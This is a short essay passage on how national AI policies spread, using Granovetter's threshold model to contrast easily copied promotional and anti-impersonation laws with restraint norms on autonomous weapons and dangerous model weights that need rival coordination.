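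Some organisations probably did push governments to adopt AI policies. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, adopted AI principles in 2019. UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, followed in 2021 and has since helped dozens of governments assess how ready they are for AI. Consultants and technology companies have encouraged such policies too. But many governments may simply have copied their neighbours, as several countries did with women's suffrage after 1930.

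Whether a country or company waits for others before adopting an AI policy depends on the kind of policy. National AI policies usually aim to promote the technology, and a country can gain from training engineers whatever others do. Its threshold in Granovetter's terms, meaning the share of others that must act before it does, is close to zero, so nobody has to persuade it. A developer deciding whether to hold back a dangerous model has a much higher threshold, because it would lose sales unless its rivals held back too.

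Laws against using AI to impersonate people protect a country's own citizens from fraud, so governments can copy them without waiting for a treaty or for someone to promote them. Norms against covert campaigns abroad, autonomous weapons and the release of dangerous model weights require each actor to give up an advantage that others might keep, so somebody has to get the main rivals to agree and hold them to the agreement.
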